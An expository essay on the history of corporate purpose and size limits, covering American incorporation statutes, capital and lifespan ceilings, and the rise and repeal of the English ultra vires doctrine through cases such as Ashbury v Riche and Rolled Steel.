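Many general laws were already broad by then. Minnesota allowed incorporation for "any lawful business" in 1858, and Oregon and Nebraska passed similar laws within six years. New York's Act of 1875 covered any lawful business except banking, insurance and railroads. At about the same time, New Jersey went further and allowed incorporation for "any lawful business or purpose whatever". Between 1876 and 1886, Maine, Colorado, Ohio and South Carolina widened their older laws in the same way. The remaining exceptions were mostly for banks, railroads and public bodies such as towns.

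### Did competition between states cause the change?

Accounts of how American corporate law became permissive often concentrate on New Jersey and Delaware. In 1888 New Jersey changed its general law to let corporations own shares in other corporations. It improved the law in 1893, and in 1896 it passed what Hamill calls the first modern liberal incorporation statute. A company could incorporate there and do most of its business elsewhere, and low taxes and easy rules attracted large New York businesses. By 1899 New Jersey was the legal home of 61 of 121 large corporations. New York had passed its own holding-company law in 1892, and Delaware passed a general law modelled on New Jersey's in 1899.

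The move from specific to general purposes began too early to fit the theory that this competition caused it. Minnesota's law came thirty years before New Jersey's change of 1888, and New Jersey itself had opened incorporation to every lawful business more than a decade before that change. Pollman concludes that the move was "already largely underway" by the late 1880s.

That conclusion is well supported for which businesses could incorporate, but it is harder to tell how broad the purposes of individual companies had become. A state could open its law to every lawful business and still hold each company to the one it had chosen, as the Connecticut Act did. Pollman acknowledges that historians have not fully traced the change. Without a large sample of purpose clauses from the 1870s and 1880s, nobody can say how many companies had kept to a single line of business and how many had already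 claimed the right to do almost anything.

New Jersey's more distinctive contribution was that, after 1888, any group of founders could set up a holding company there by filing papers. The Pennsylvania Railroad had needed years of political influence to get one. A narrow purpose clause was much less of an obstacle if a company's owners could put each new business into a separate subsidiary.

Scholars still argue over whether the competition among states was a "race to the bottom", in which states let managers write their own rules at the shareholders' expense. Those who disagree reply that investors would avoid companies incorporated in states that allowed this, so managers had reason to choose states with good laws. Both sides judge the results mainly by what happened to shareholders, and give little attention to people who relied on a corporation without owning its shares, such as a farmer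 who needed a turnpike.

Competition also made it difficult for a single state to bring limits back. In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, then governor of New Jersey, sponsored the Seven Sisters, a group of laws against monopolies that banned new holding companies. Many businesses moved their charters to other states, and by 1915 Delaware was clearly the favourite of public companies. A state that tried to restore strict purpose clauses would have faced the same problem, although the Seven Sisters did not deal with those clauses.

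A federal system of charters could have prevented companies from moving to a more lenient state. Presidents Theodore Roosevelt, Taft and Wilson all supported federal incorporation or licensing, and members of Congress introduced twenty bills on the subject between 1903 and 1914. None became law, and by the 1930s liberal incorporation laws had spread across the country.

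## What became of limits on lifespan, capital and land?

By the 1880s many American states let people incorporate for almost any lawful business, but their general laws often kept numerical limits on corporations. A corporation might have to end after 20, 30 or 50 years. The law might also cap its authorised capital, meaning the total face value of the shares it could issue, and the amount of land it could own.

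A well-known history of these limits appears in Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Liggett v. Lee* (1933), a U.S. Supreme Court case about chain stores. Thirteen companies had challenged a 1931 Florida law that charged an annual licence fee for every shop, from $5 for a single store to as much as $50 for each store after a chain's seventy-fifth. The Court accepted that a state could tax chains more heavily, but struck down the higher rates for chains that operated in more than one county. Brandeis would have upheld those rates too. He argued that because a state could bar corporations from local business, it could charge them what it liked for permission. To explain why Florida might distrust large corporations, he described how the states had once restricted their size, and cited the old statutes in his footnotes.

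Neither side had raised this history, so the companies' lawyers had no chance to answer it, and Justice Cardozo, who also dissented, declined to rely on it. The dates and sums come from statutes and can be checked, but Brandeis's account of what legislators feared is less certain.

### Mortmain and the fear of owners who never die

The limit on land is the oldest of the three. In medieval England a lord collected a payment when a tenant died and the heir took over, and controlled the land while an heir was a child. A monastery never died or left an heir, so a lord lost this income for good when a tenant gave land to one. Lawyers called such ownership mortmain, or "dead hand". A statute of 1279 forbade transfers of land to religious bodies, and another of 1391 extended the rule to guilds and towns. The Crown could license exceptions.

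American legislatures limited corporate landholding even though they had no feudal lords to protect. In June 1811 Massachusetts let a company in Dorchester hold up to $50,000 of land and buildings and $100,000 of other property, according to an act in the Maine State Legislature's collection. The company could hold only what it needed to make cotton and iron in that town, so the dollar limits reinforced the restriction on its purpose. A cotton company in Sharon, chartered four months earlier, had a land limit of $25,000, according to another act in the collection. Maryland limited land by acreage instead, and until 1918 a mining company there could hold no more than 500 acres, or 1,000 in Allegany County.

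Brandeis attributed the ceilings on capital to fear of monopoly and of employers' power over workers. He thought people also worried that corporations would absorb more and more capital and, because they could last for ever, cause harm like that of mortmain. A corporation can keep adding to its property, which is not divided among heirs as a rich man's fortune is. He wrote that this worry was "doubtless" why early statutes gave corporations a fixed term, but he quoted no legislator who said so.

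Hilt (2017), in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access*, suggests that states had a different motive for fixed terms, to gain leverage over companies. A company that needs a new charter in twenty years has a reason to behave well, and the state can change the charter's conditions at renewal. This would explain why a legislature might set a term even for a company it hoped would last.

The end of a charter's term threatened a corporation's owners only if the legislature was hostile and no general incorporation law was open to them. Otherwise they could ask for an extension, or form a new corporation and transfer the business to it. Congress chartered the Bank of the United States in 1791 and refused to renew the charter in 1811. The bank, then the largest corporation in the country according to Sylla and Wright, had to liquidate. In 1832 Jackson vetoed a new charter for its even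 larger successor. Fixed terms mattered less for other corporations. The New York State Legislature created the Chemung Canal Bank in 1833 with a term ending on 1 January 1863, and the bank is still in business.

### How high were the ceilings?

New York's Act of 1811 limited a manufacturing company to $100,000 of capital and a life of twenty years. The company could have at most nine directors, all of them shareholders living in the state. The legislature later set lower capital limits for some industries, such as $60,000 for leather and $50,000 for salt. It first passed the Act for a limited time, and Seavoy (1972) dates the Act's enactment without a time limit to 1821.

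Special charters limited capital too. One that Illinois granted in 1837, reproduced by the Papers of Abraham Lincoln, allowed a company 1,000 shares of $100 each. If investors applied for more, the organisers had to divide the shares among them. The charter also capped the company's debts at half the capital investors had subscribed. Without such a rule, the company could have borrowed the money it was not allowed to raise by selling shares.

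The table gives the ceilings that Brandeis found in the general laws of five states, with limits on corporate lifespan from his notes and from Hilt. The Massachusetts figures are for manufacturers.

| State | Early ceiling | Later ceilings | Ceiling removed | Limit on corporate life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | $100,000 (1811) | $2 million (1875), $5 million (1881) | 1890 | 20 years (1811) |
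| Massachusetts | $200,000 (1851) | $500,000 (1855), $1 million (1871) | 1899 | None in 1860 |
| Pennsylvania | $500,000 (1863) | $1 million, or $5 million for iron and steel (1874) | 1905 | Limited in 1860 |
| Vermont | $1 million (by 1906) | $10 million, with exceptions (1911) | 1915 | None in 1860 |
| Michigan | $100,000 (1846) | $25 million for some companies (1903), $50 million (1917) | 1921 | 30 years (kept in 1921) |

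Hilt found that only 41 per cent of the 27 general laws for manufacturers in force in 1860 set a ceiling on capital, so Brandeis overstated when he called such ceilings "long universal". None of the mid-Atlantic states had one, though New York brought ceilings back in its business corporation law of 1875. Brandeis's own footnote records that Pennsylvania's first broad law, in 1849, had no ceiling. Some states worried more about companies that were too small. Of the laws in force in 1860, 37 per cent set a minimum, and Pennsylvania's earlier law for ironmakers required at least $100,000 of capital, the most that New York had allowed in 1811.

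Limits on corporate lifespan were more common. Hilt's regional figures imply that about three-quarters of the 27 laws had one, although the chapter gives the total as 24 per cent, apparently by mistake. The average term was 39.5 years. Some states adopted one limit without the other. Iowa's 1847 law limited companies to twenty years but set no ceiling on capital, while Connecticut set a ceiling but let companies last indefinitely.

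### One mine, three companies

A large business could ask the legislature for a special charter with a higher limit on capital. Legislatures set the capital in each special charter separately, as Hamill notes, so a low limit in the general law did not bind a company with enough influence. A business could also get around the limit without anyone's permission.

Suppose a state limits each mining company to $3 million of capital and 500 acres, as Maryland did. Ten investors need $7 million to mine 1,400 acres of coal. They form three companies. Two each take 500 acres and issue $2.5 million of shares, and the third takes 400 acres and issues $2 million. Each investor buys a tenth of every company, and together they elect the same directors to all three boards. An official who checks each company separately will find it within the limits. The investors also gain some protection, because if an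 explosion bankrupts one company, its creditors generally cannot take the property of the other two.

This arrangement can fail if the investors sell their shares. If six of them sell their holdings in the richest mine, its new owners may elect different directors and compete with the other two mines. The investors can prevent this with a trust. They transfer all their shares to a few trustees, who vote them together, and receive certificates that entitle them to part of the combined profits. An investor can sell his certificates but can no longer sell his interest in one mine separately. Because the trust is not a corporation, the ceiling does not apply to it.

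New York's highest court ruled against the sugar trust in 1890. A state legislative committee, quoted by Brandeis, reported in 1897 that the trusts had then dissolved their agreements and incorporated the same businesses in New Jersey and elsewhere.

The new form was a holding company, a parent corporation that the ten investors could set up to own the shares of all three mining companies. They would face two problems at home. Most states did not let one corporation own another's shares, and New York made only narrow exceptions, such as for shares in a supplier or shares taken in payment of a debt. A parent that issued $7 million of its own shares to buy the three companies would also exceed the $3 million ceiling. Buying only a bare majority of the shares in each would still require about $3.6 million.

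New Jersey solved both problems for companies like this by letting corporations own shares in other corporations and have enormous amounts of capital. In 1904 the seven largest trusts had New Jersey charters and a combined capital of more than $2.5 billion. The state where the mines were could keep its ceiling, and each of the three mining companies would still comply.

Liggett, the drugstore company that gave the 1933 case its name, ran 549 stores and was at the bottom of a chain of ownership of this kind. The United Drug Company controlled Liggett through its shares, and Drug, Inc. had bought United Drug's shares in 1928.

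### Did numbers last longer than purposes?

A numerical limit is easier to check than a purpose. A clerk can compare a company's capital with the figure in the statute, but it may take a judge to decide whether a canal company needs a bank. Numerical limits are also easy to change, because a legislator can support raising a ceiling from $500,000 to $1 million without opposing ceilings in principle.

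In general incorporation laws, limits on capital and lifespan lasted longer than limits on purpose. By 1860 only 11 per cent of the laws in Hilt's sample listed the industries a company could enter, far fewer than had a ceiling on capital or a fixed term. Laws that covered any lawful purpose became common after 1875, while Missouri kept a ceiling on capital until 1927 and Texas still had one for certain corporations in 1933. In 1903 almost half the states still limited corporations to between 20 and 50 years. These figures do not measure how long individual companies kept narrow purpose clauses.

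Many of the ceilings on capital that lasted also no longer limited much. Michigan's rose 500-fold between 1846 and 1917. Maine's was $50,000 in 1862, and the state raised it four times, the last time to $10 million in 1891, before dropping it in 1901. Inflation cannot explain Maine's increases, because prices overall were no higher in 1891 than in 1862.

States occasionally lowered their ceilings on capital. New York limited ocean shipping companies to $2 million in 1852 and raised the limit in stages to $20 million in 1867, but cut it to $4 million in 1875. From 1911, Vermont allowed a company to have more than $10 million of capital unless a judge of the state's supreme court thought this would tend to create a monopoly or restrain competition. The legislature repealed the rule four years later.

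A legislature could also loosen the limits on a company's capital and purpose at the same time. The Maryland State Archives have the charter of a cotton company with 1,000 shares of $50 each. In December 1813 a single act doubled the number of shares and let the company enter any other branch of manufacturing. Once the legislature was considering a company's charter, changing the purpose was apparently no harder than changing the capital.

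New York's manufacturing corporations of 1811 had fixed terms. Such terms later disappeared so completely that scholars now list indefinite duration among the essential features of a corporation, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Business of Privateering Contributed to the Evolution of Corporate Law* (2026) notes.

### Why did states remove the ceilings?

Brandeis thought that states relaxed these limits mainly because they were competing for revenue, in a race he called one "not of diligence but of laxity". States commonly based filing fees and annual taxes on a company's capital, so a cap on capital also limited what a state could collect. If a company incorporated elsewhere, its home state lost both the revenue and much of its control over the company.

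Officials at the time also cited competition from other states. In 1892 the governor of New York approved a special charter for General Electric because the company would otherwise have incorporated in New Jersey. A Massachusetts committee gave similar reasons for the state's new law of 1903. Michigan's governor complained in 1921 that most of the state's businesses were organising elsewhere and returning as out-of-state corporations, and the legislature removed its ceiling on capital that year.

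This is good evidence about why states abolished ceilings, but not about why they had raised them earlier. Massachusetts more than doubled its ceiling for manufacturers in 1855, when a company could not easily incorporate in one state and operate in another, as Hilt explains. Legislators may have raised it simply because factories were getting more expensive.

The main argument against ceilings is that they kept companies from growing to an efficient size. If a modern steelworks costs $4 million, a $1 million ceiling forces the state's ironmasters to build smaller works and charge more for steel. Brandeis considered it "debatable" that larger companies were more efficient, and cited studies that questioned it. Lamoreaux, in *Antitrust Regulation*, finds that later American policymakers sometimes erred by treating size itself as an evil, and at other times by failing to see that an efficient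 company could also behave badly.

Ceilings on capital did not separate these cases well. The owners of a chain of shops could divide it among as many companies as they liked with little effect on how the shops ran, but the owners of a steelworks could not easily split a furnace. The ceiling was therefore hardest to avoid where a business had the best technical reason to be large. Pennsylvania's legislature seems to have recognised this in 1874, when it gave iron and steel companies a ceiling five times as high as that for other companies.

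## How did English law adopt and then abandon ultra vires?

English judges developed the ultra vires doctrine for railway companies a generation before they applied it to companies formed by registration. Parliament created each railway company by its own Act, which described the line and gave the company power to raise money, take land and charge fares. In the railway boom of the 1840s, directors also wanted to spend the company's money on docks, steamships and neighbouring lines. Some shareholders who had paid for one railway went to court to stop them.

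### Holding railways to their lines

The directors of the Eastern Counties Railway wanted more traffic from the port of Harwich, so they planned to guarantee investors in a new steamship company there a 5 per cent dividend and the eventual return of their capital. In *Colman v Eastern Counties Railway* (1846), a shareholder asked for an injunction against the plan. The directors replied that the ships would bring passengers to the railway, and that a rival company was behind the lawsuit.

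The judge, Lord Langdale, granted the injunction anyway. He held that the directors could use the company's money only for the purposes stated in its Act, or for what the railway properly required. The directors' argument would have left no limit, since almost any business near a station might bring in passengers.

Colman acted before the railway had committed itself to anybody, but in 1851 the Court of Common Pleas had to deal with a promise it had already made. The railway had agreed to lease the East Anglian company's lines and to pay for that company's bills in Parliament. When it refused to pay, the court held that it did not have to, because the railway's Act gave it no power to spend money on another company's bills. A rule that had protected shareholders from their directors now also let the company out of an inconvenient contract. The judges added that the Act was a public statute,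 so the East Anglian must have known its limits.

In *Eastern Counties Railway v Hawkes* (1855), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made a railway company complete a land purchase that the company argued was beyond its powers. The company had agreed to buy the property of a landowner, Hawkes, who had agreed not to oppose a bill for a new line. Parliament passed the bill, but the company gave up the line. The Lords enforced the purchase because buying land for a planned line was part of a railway company's business. They also accepted as settled law that a company created for a special purpose could not spend its funds on anything else, however desirable.

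### The Belgian railway

This did not settle how ultra vires applied to companies formed by registration. Their founders wrote their own objects, and Parliament had never considered what business each company should pursue. The House of Lords addressed the question in *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche* (1875).

The Ashbury company had registered under the 1862 Act. Its memorandum listed its objects as making, selling and hiring out railway carriages and other railway equipment, and carrying on business as "mechanical engineers and general contractors". It could also trade in timber, coal, metals and other materials. Its articles purported to let it extend its business beyond these objects by a special resolution, which needed a three-quarters majority.

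The Chambre des Représentants' *Concession des chemins de fer d'Anvers à Tournai* records that in March 1864 the Belgian government introduced a bill that would let it grant a concession for a direct railway from Antwerp to Tournai. The Ashbury directors acquired the concession and contracted for Riche and his brother to build the line with money the company supplied. The company later repudiated the contract. Riche sued for damages, and the company pleaded that the contract had been ultra vires.

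Riche argued first that the words "general contractors" covered building a railway. Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, disagreed. Because the words followed "mechanical engineers", he read them as covering only contracts connected with that trade. Otherwise they would have authorised contracts of every kind, even fire and marine insurance. The company therefore had no power to build the Belgian railway, though it could have sold carriages to it.

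Riche also argued that the shareholders had learned of the contract and ratified it. The judges in the court below had divided equally, which left Riche's earlier victory in place. One of them, Mr Justice Blackburn, started from the rule in *Sutton's Hospital* that a corporation can generally make any contract a person can. He accepted that the 1862 Act limited what directors could do and what a majority of shareholders could impose on the rest. But he found nothing in the Act showing that Parliament meant to stop the company itself from making a contract that all its members wanted.

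The House of Lords unanimously took the opposite view. Lord Cairns reasoned that shareholders could alter one of the company's founding documents, the articles, but the Act barred them from altering the objects in the other, the memorandum. Letting them ratify a contract outside those objects would let them get around that bar. He said the contract would have been void even if every shareholder had been in the room and approved it. The article about special resolutions could not authorize the contract, because the company could not give itself a power that the Act withheld. Since the contract was void from the start, there was nothing to ratify.

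In a passage quoted in Robson's *On Company Law* (1916), Lord Hatherley explained why Parliament might have wanted this. In return for limited liability, the Act made shareholders state publicly how much capital the company would have and what it would do with it. People dealing with the company would then know that it could spend its money only on that class of business. Shareholders would know this too, and could choose whether to invest in making carriages without the company spending their money on a railway.

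The Lords' decision protected shareholders who had not wanted to risk their money on a railway abroad, and creditors who expected the company to make carriages. But Riche had also dealt with the company, and he lost his claim. Blackburn's approach would have let shareholders stop the contract beforehand, but would have let the contractor enforce it once all of them had approved it.

In a later case also quoted by Robson, *Baroness Wenlock v River Dee Company*, Lord Justice Bowen criticised Blackburn for assuming that a company had the powers of a natural person and then looking for words that took them away. Bowen called a company formed under an Act a "statutory creature" and thought that judges should look only to the statute for its powers. This is a good reason not to assume general capacity, but it does not by itself show that Parliament wanted innocent contractors to go unpaid, because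 a legislature can forbid a company to do something and still make it honour its contracts.

The Privy Council, then Canada's final court of appeal, held that an Ontario mining company had the capacity of a natural person. The company had received its charter under the Great Seal of the province, so the older rule for chartered corporations applied. After that decision, Robson, a Canadian judge, defended the Lords' choice. He thought shareholders would be surprised to learn that the directors of companies chartered this way could lawfully carry on any business they pleased. He called limited action the counterpart of limited liability. He considered an injunction inadequate protection because no shareholder could watch the directors closely enough to stop every unauthorised venture in time.

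Creditors were even less able to stop an ultra vires transaction. Goldenberg (1975), in *The Doctrine of Ultra Vires*, a paper on possible reforms in Alberta, notes that ordinary creditors could not restrain a solvent company from spending its money outside its objects. Courts rejected the argument that a company held its capital in trust for them. A bank that lent to a carriage-maker therefore benefited from the rule mainly if the company failed, because Riche and others with ultra vires contracts would not be competing for its remaining assets.

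### Engines, omnibuses and gifts

Five years after *Ashbury*, the Lords relaxed the doctrine in *Attorney General v Great Eastern Railway* (1880). A railway company had agreed to hire out locomotives and rolling stock to the neighbouring Southend company, although no Act expressly authorised the hiring. The Master of the Rolls had granted an injunction to stop it, but the Court of Appeal had discharged the injunction by two judges to one.

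The Lords upheld the contract. Lord Selborne said that judges should apply the doctrine reasonably and accept whatever was fairly "incidental to, or consequential upon" what Parliament had authorised, unless Parliament had expressly forbidden it. Blackburn, by then a member of the House of Lords, accepted that an Act prohibited whatever it did not expressly or impliedly authorise, but agreed that this did not rule out things a company might reasonably do for its main purpose.

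Companies still could not be sure what the test allowed. In *Attorney General v Mersey Railway Co* (1907), a railway had started running omnibuses from its station through a town. They connected with the trains but also carried ordinary passengers for any distance. The House of Lords held that this was a separate omnibus business and not incidental to the railway. The railway would have had a stronger case if the buses had carried only its own passengers.

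Gifts raised the same difficulty, since a company gets nothing definite in return. In *Hutton v West Cork Railway* (1883), a company that had sold its railway and was winding up wanted to compensate its officials and reward its directors. The Court of Appeal refused. Bowen accepted that a company could treat its staff generously, but only if that helped its business. Otherwise there were to be "no cakes and ale", and this company no longer had a business. But in 1921 a judge let the chemical manufacturer Brunner Mond give £100,000 to universities and scientific institutions, because the company needed trained chemists.

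Judges implied such powers out of necessity. *From Ultra Vires to Agency* (1986) cites Lord Justice Buckley, who explained in *Re Horsley & Weight* that a company needs implied powers in practice to pursue its objects effectively. But solicitors did not want their clients to depend on a judge's view of what was incidental, so they began to write everything into the memorandum.

### How solicitors drafted around the rule

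No official checked how many objects founders put in a memorandum. A company formed to grow rubber could also list mining, shipping, banking and dealing in shares. By the early twentieth century, many memoranda ran to dozens of paragraphs.

Judges at first resisted by looking for a company's main object and treating everything else in its memorandum as a means to it. In *Re German Date Coffee Co* (1882), a company had formed to exploit a German patent for making coffee from dates, but it never got the patent. It was solvent and was making date coffee in Hamburg without one. Most shareholders wanted to carry on, but two asked the court to wind the company up. The court did so because the main object had become impossible and the general words in the memorandum only supported that object.

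Solicitors responded by adding another paragraph, which declared that each object in the list was to be read as independent, not as merely supporting the first. The House of Lords considered such a paragraph in *Cotman v Brougham* (1918). Essequibo Rubber and Tobacco Estates, registered in 1910, had underwritten a share issue by the Anglo-Cuban Oil, Bitumen and Asphalt Company, promising to take up shares that other investors did not buy. Both companies later went into liquidation, and Essequibo's liquidator argued that a rubber company had no power to underwrite shares in an asphalt company.

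Essequibo's memorandum allowed it to deal in the shares of other companies, and its last paragraph made that object independent of growing rubber. The Lords reluctantly upheld the transaction. Lord Wrenbury complained that the practice was to "bury beneath a mass of words" a company's purpose. But the registrar had accepted the memorandum, and his certificate was conclusive proof that the company had met the Act's requirements, so a judge could no longer rule that the company had failed to state its objects properly. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Warrington had wondered whether the registrar could have refused to register the memorandum.

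Lord Parker pointed out in the same case that the people the clause protected had opposite interests. Narrow objects reduced the risk to shareholders, but wide objects were safer for people contracting with the company because their contracts were less likely to be void. Founders could avoid upsetting either group by listing every possible object and telling investors informally what the company planned to do, though this gave shareholders no legal protection against a change of business.

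Because a list of objects could still leave something out, companies began giving their directors the power to fill the gap. The Court of Appeal considered such a power in *Bell Houses Ltd v City Wall Properties Ltd* (1966). Bell Houses built housing estates. Its chairman, Randal Bell, controlled the company and had got to know people who financed property development. City Wall, another developer, needed £1 million of short-term finance. Bell introduced it to a lender, and his company claimed an agreed commission of £20,000.

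City Wall denied that there was a contract. On the Friday before the trial, its barrister raised a new defence, that arranging finance for other people was outside Bell Houses' objects. Mr Justice Mocatta agreed and dismissed the claim. The defence did nothing to protect Bell Houses' shareholders or creditors, who would have been better off if City Wall had paid.

Bell Houses' memorandum included a paragraph that let it carry on any other business which, "in the opinion of the board of directors", it could advantageously combine with its existing business. The Court of Appeal reversed Mocatta's decision. The directors had authorised Bell to run the company, and he honestly thought that earning the commission would help it. That was enough under the paragraph, even if a judge would have disagreed with him. The directors still had to believe in some connection with the company's business, but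 a developer could connect almost anything to housing.

Mocatta had also raised the question of whether an outsider could rely on a company's lack of capacity at all, especially after the company had done its part. The Court of Appeal did not need to answer it. Goldenberg describes a related 1967 Canadian case in which a court refused to let a borrower avoid repaying a loan by arguing that the lender had no power to make it. Goldenberg thought this was clearly right, because otherwise the borrower would get a windfall at the lender's expense.

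The company lawyer K. W. Wedderburn called his article on *Bell Houses* "The Death of Ultra Vires". The doctrine was nearly dead for companies with good solicitors, but it could still defeat claims by people who dealt with companies whose documents were narrower. Those people had usually had no part in drafting the documents.

### Coke, pigs and the public register

Anyone could inspect a registered company's memorandum and articles at the Companies Registry, so courts presumed that everyone dealing with the company knew what was in them, even if they had never heard of the registry. This rule was called constructive notice.

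Constructive notice worked only against outsiders. Some lawyers thought a supplier should also be able to benefit from powers in articles he had not read, such as a power for the board to delegate its authority to one director. Lord Justice Sargant rejected this view in a case in the 1920s. He said constructive notice was a negative doctrine that operated against people who had failed to inquire, so it did not let them claim to have relied on a document they never saw.

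*Re Jon Beauforte (London) Ltd* (1953) shows how harsh this could be. The company's objects covered making gowns and similar clothing, but it switched to making veneered panels. When it went into liquidation, it had not paid a builder, a veneer supplier or a fuel merchant who had supplied coke for its new factory. The judge held that the panel business was ultra vires and rejected all three claims. Goldenberg stresses that the fuel merchant did not actually know that the company had no power to make panels.

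The coke claim was harder to reject than the others, because a dressmaker also needs fuel to heat its workshop. If the merchant had thought that the coke was for making gowns, he would have had a good argument that he should be paid. But the company had ordered the coke on notepaper that described the company as a maker of veneered panels, so he knew what the coke was for. Under the doctrine of constructive notice, he was also treated as knowing that the memorandum did not allow that business.

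The second case involved a bank that had the memorandum in its files. Introductions Ltd was set up around the time of the 1951 Festival of Britain to provide services for overseas visitors. After several years, its only business was breeding pigs, which its objects did not cover. National Provincial Bank lent it money and took debentures, which gave the bank a claim on the company's assets as security. When the company failed, its liquidator challenged the debentures. According to the headnote in Lloyd's Law Reports' *Introductions, Ltd. v. National Provincial Bank, Ltd* (1969), the issue was whether debentures could be valid if they secured money for an ultra vires activity.

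The bank had an apparently good answer, because the company's memorandum listed a power to borrow money and, as in *Cotman*, made every item in the list an independent object. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Lord Justice Harman held that borrowing was not an end in itself, so a company must borrow for some purpose, and it could not turn a power into an object just by calling it one. The bank had been sent the memorandum and knew that the money was for pigs, so it could not enforce its security. Constructive notice would have led to the same result even if the bank had never seen the document.

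In *Re David Payne & Co* (1904), a company borrowed money that it intended to spend outside its objects, and the lender kept its security because it did not know about the plan. As in the coke case, an outsider who knew more about a customer's business could be worse off.

The courts sometimes softened the doctrine's effects. The Birkbeck, a building society, ran a bank for decades without the power to do so and collapsed in 1911. In *Sinclair v Brougham* (1914), the House of Lords refused to let the depositors sue for repayment as a debt, because that would have indirectly enforced the void contracts. But it let them share what was left with the society's members, in proportion to what each had put in. Goldenberg considers such remedies too limited and technical to protect creditors reliably.

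### Capacity and abuse of power

*Jon Beauforte* and *Introductions* both depended on what the outsider knew. Under the strict doctrine, that knowledge should have been irrelevant, because a contract the company has no capacity to make is void however innocent the other party is. If the outsider's knowledge makes a difference, the company must have had the capacity to make the contract, and the real complaint is that its directors misused a power it had.

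The Court of Appeal separated these two problems in *Rolled Steel Products v British Steel* (1986). Rolled Steel had guaranteed another company's debts to a supplier that later became part of British Steel, and had given security for the guarantee. One of its directors, Mr Shenkman, had personally guaranteed the same debts, so he gained from the deal and Rolled Steel did not. Under Rolled Steel's articles, he should have declared his interest before the board voted, and without a declaration he did not count towards the minimum number of directors needed for a valid vote. The supplier's solicitors had drafted the minutes of the board meeting, which did not mention a declaration.

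The trial judge held that the guarantee was ultra vires and void because the directors had given it for a purpose that did not benefit the company. The Court of Appeal disagreed on this point, because Rolled Steel's memorandum allowed it to give guarantees and it therefore had the capacity to give this one, even for a bad reason. Lord Justice Browne-Wilkinson wanted to confine the term ultra vires to things a company "cannot do at all", rather than things it cannot properly do.

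A transaction beyond the company's capacity was still void, as in *Ashbury*. But if the directors had abused a power the company had, the transaction bound the company unless the outsider had notice of the abuse. The shareholders could also unanimously approve such a transaction. The distinction usually made little difference to shareholders who wanted to stop a transaction or sue the directors.

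British Steel still could not enforce the guarantee, because the directors had exceeded their authority and the supplier had notice of it. Under a rule dating from *Royal British Bank v Turquand* (1856), an outsider acting in good faith could normally assume that a company had followed its own internal procedures. Lord Justice Slade held that the supplier could not rely on this rule, because it knew about Shenkman's personal interest and the law treated it as knowing the articles.

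On this analysis, the pig loan had been a misuse of a real power to borrow, and the lender had known about the misuse. The bank would still have lost, but under the law of agency. The court also rejected the reasoning of a 1932 judgment that had treated a pension for a former director's widow as beyond the company's capacity because it did not benefit the business. Ultra vires became much narrower, since a company now lacked capacity only if its documents, read as a whole, gave it no power to enter a transaction of that kind.

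### Repeal, in four attempts

Committees had been proposing to abolish the doctrine for forty years by the time the Court of Appeal clarified it. The Cohen Committee recommended in 1945 that every company have the same powers as an individual in its dealings with outsiders. The objects clause would then be only a contract between the company and its shareholders about what the directors could do.

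Parliament did not adopt this. One difficulty was constructive notice. If a company could legally breed pigs but its documents barred the directors from doing so, an outsider would still be treated as knowing that the directors had disobeyed. He could therefore lose his case because the directors lacked authority, even though the company had capacity. To protect him, reformers had to change both ultra vires and constructive notice.

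Parliament made a company's objects easier to alter. From 1890 a company could change them for certain listed reasons with a court's approval. The Companies Act 1948 let shareholders do so by special resolution, without going to court unless some shareholders objected. This weakened Lord Cairns's argument in *Ashbury*, which had depended on the objects being fixed. But an alteration did not validate ultra vires contracts the company had already made, so it did not help a supplier who was unpaid under one.

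The Jenkins Committee of 1962 was more cautious than the Cohen Committee. It proposed keeping the ultra vires doctrine but replacing constructive notice with statutory rules to protect people who dealt with a company in good faith. This would have directly addressed the coke supplier's problem, but Parliament did not enact it either.

The change came from the First Company Law Directive, which the European Economic Community adopted in 1968. It required member states to make companies honour acts done by their governing bodies, even acts outside the company's objects. A state could make an exception where the outsider knew that the act was outside the objects, or could not have been unaware of it. But publishing the company's documents was not enough to prove that the outsider knew, so a company could not use constructive notice as a defence.

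Britain joined the Community in 1973, and section 9 of the European Communities Act 1972 put the Directive into effect. If a person dealt with a company in good faith, the law treated any transaction "decided on by the directors" as within the company's capacity. The person did not have to check the company's documents, and anyone who disputed their good faith had to disprove it.

The wording left it unclear whether the directors had decided on the transaction if a factory manager ordered the coke. The section also helped only the person dealing with the company, so City Wall could still have raised its last-minute defence against Bell Houses. Parliament carried the section over into the Companies Act 1985 without fixing either problem.

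In 1986 Dan Prentice, an Oxford law professor, reviewed the doctrine for the government and recommended that lack of capacity should no longer invalidate a company's acts. The Companies Act 1989 made this change for both companies and outsiders, with effect from 1991. It separately protected people who dealt with a company in good faith from limits on the directors' authority. It also let a company state its object as carrying on business as a "general commercial company", which covered any trade, so solicitors no longer needed to draft long lists of objects.

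Another section of the 1989 Act would have abolished constructive notice generally, but the government never brought it into force. The more specific protections made that section much less important.

The Companies Act 2006 completed the change. Under section 31, a company's objects are unrestricted unless its articles specifically restrict them, so most new companies have no objects clause. Under section 39, nobody can challenge the validity of a company's act on the ground that its constitution deprived it of capacity. Section 40 protects outsiders from limits on the directors' authority. These sections took effect in October 2009.

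| In force from | Could an outsider enforce a contract outside the objects? | Could the company enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1875 (*Ashbury*) | No | Unsettled |
| 1973 (1972 Act) | Yes, if he acted in good faith and the directors had decided on it | Unsettled |
| 1991 (1989 Act) | Yes, if he acted in good faith | Yes |
| 2009 (2006 Act) | Yes, if he acted in good faith | Yes |

The table covers only contracts that the company's documents did not authorise, even by implication. It leaves out charities, for which Parliament made an exception.

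Goldenberg, writing between the first and second of these statutes, found general agreement among business people, law reformers and draftsmen that the doctrine had outlived its usefulness. *Bell Houses* helps explain why. Companies with good legal advice could already do what they liked, and a clause that let directors form their own opinion gave shareholders little protection. The doctrine now mostly harmed outsiders such as the fuel merchant, the kind of people Lord Hatherley had hoped to protect.

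### What an objects clause still does

Founders can still restrict their company to one line of business, and some do, for example when several families or firms own it jointly. Companies formed before October 2009 may also have restrictions nobody has thought about for years. The 2006 Act automatically moved their objects clauses into their articles. These clauses continue to limit the directors until the shareholders remove them.

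Suppose three sisters set up a bakery company whose articles restrict it to baking and selling bread. The two who are directors decide to open a nightclub and sign a ten-year lease in the company's name. The third sister, who holds a quarter of the shares, wants nothing to do with the nightclub.

The landlord can enforce the lease. Section 40 presumes that he acted in good faith, and he had no duty to look at the articles. Even if he had read them and knew that the directors were exceeding their powers, that alone would not be bad faith. The company would have to prove more, such as that he was helping the directors to strip it of its money. The bank in *Introductions* could rely on the same protection today, even though it had the memorandum in its files.

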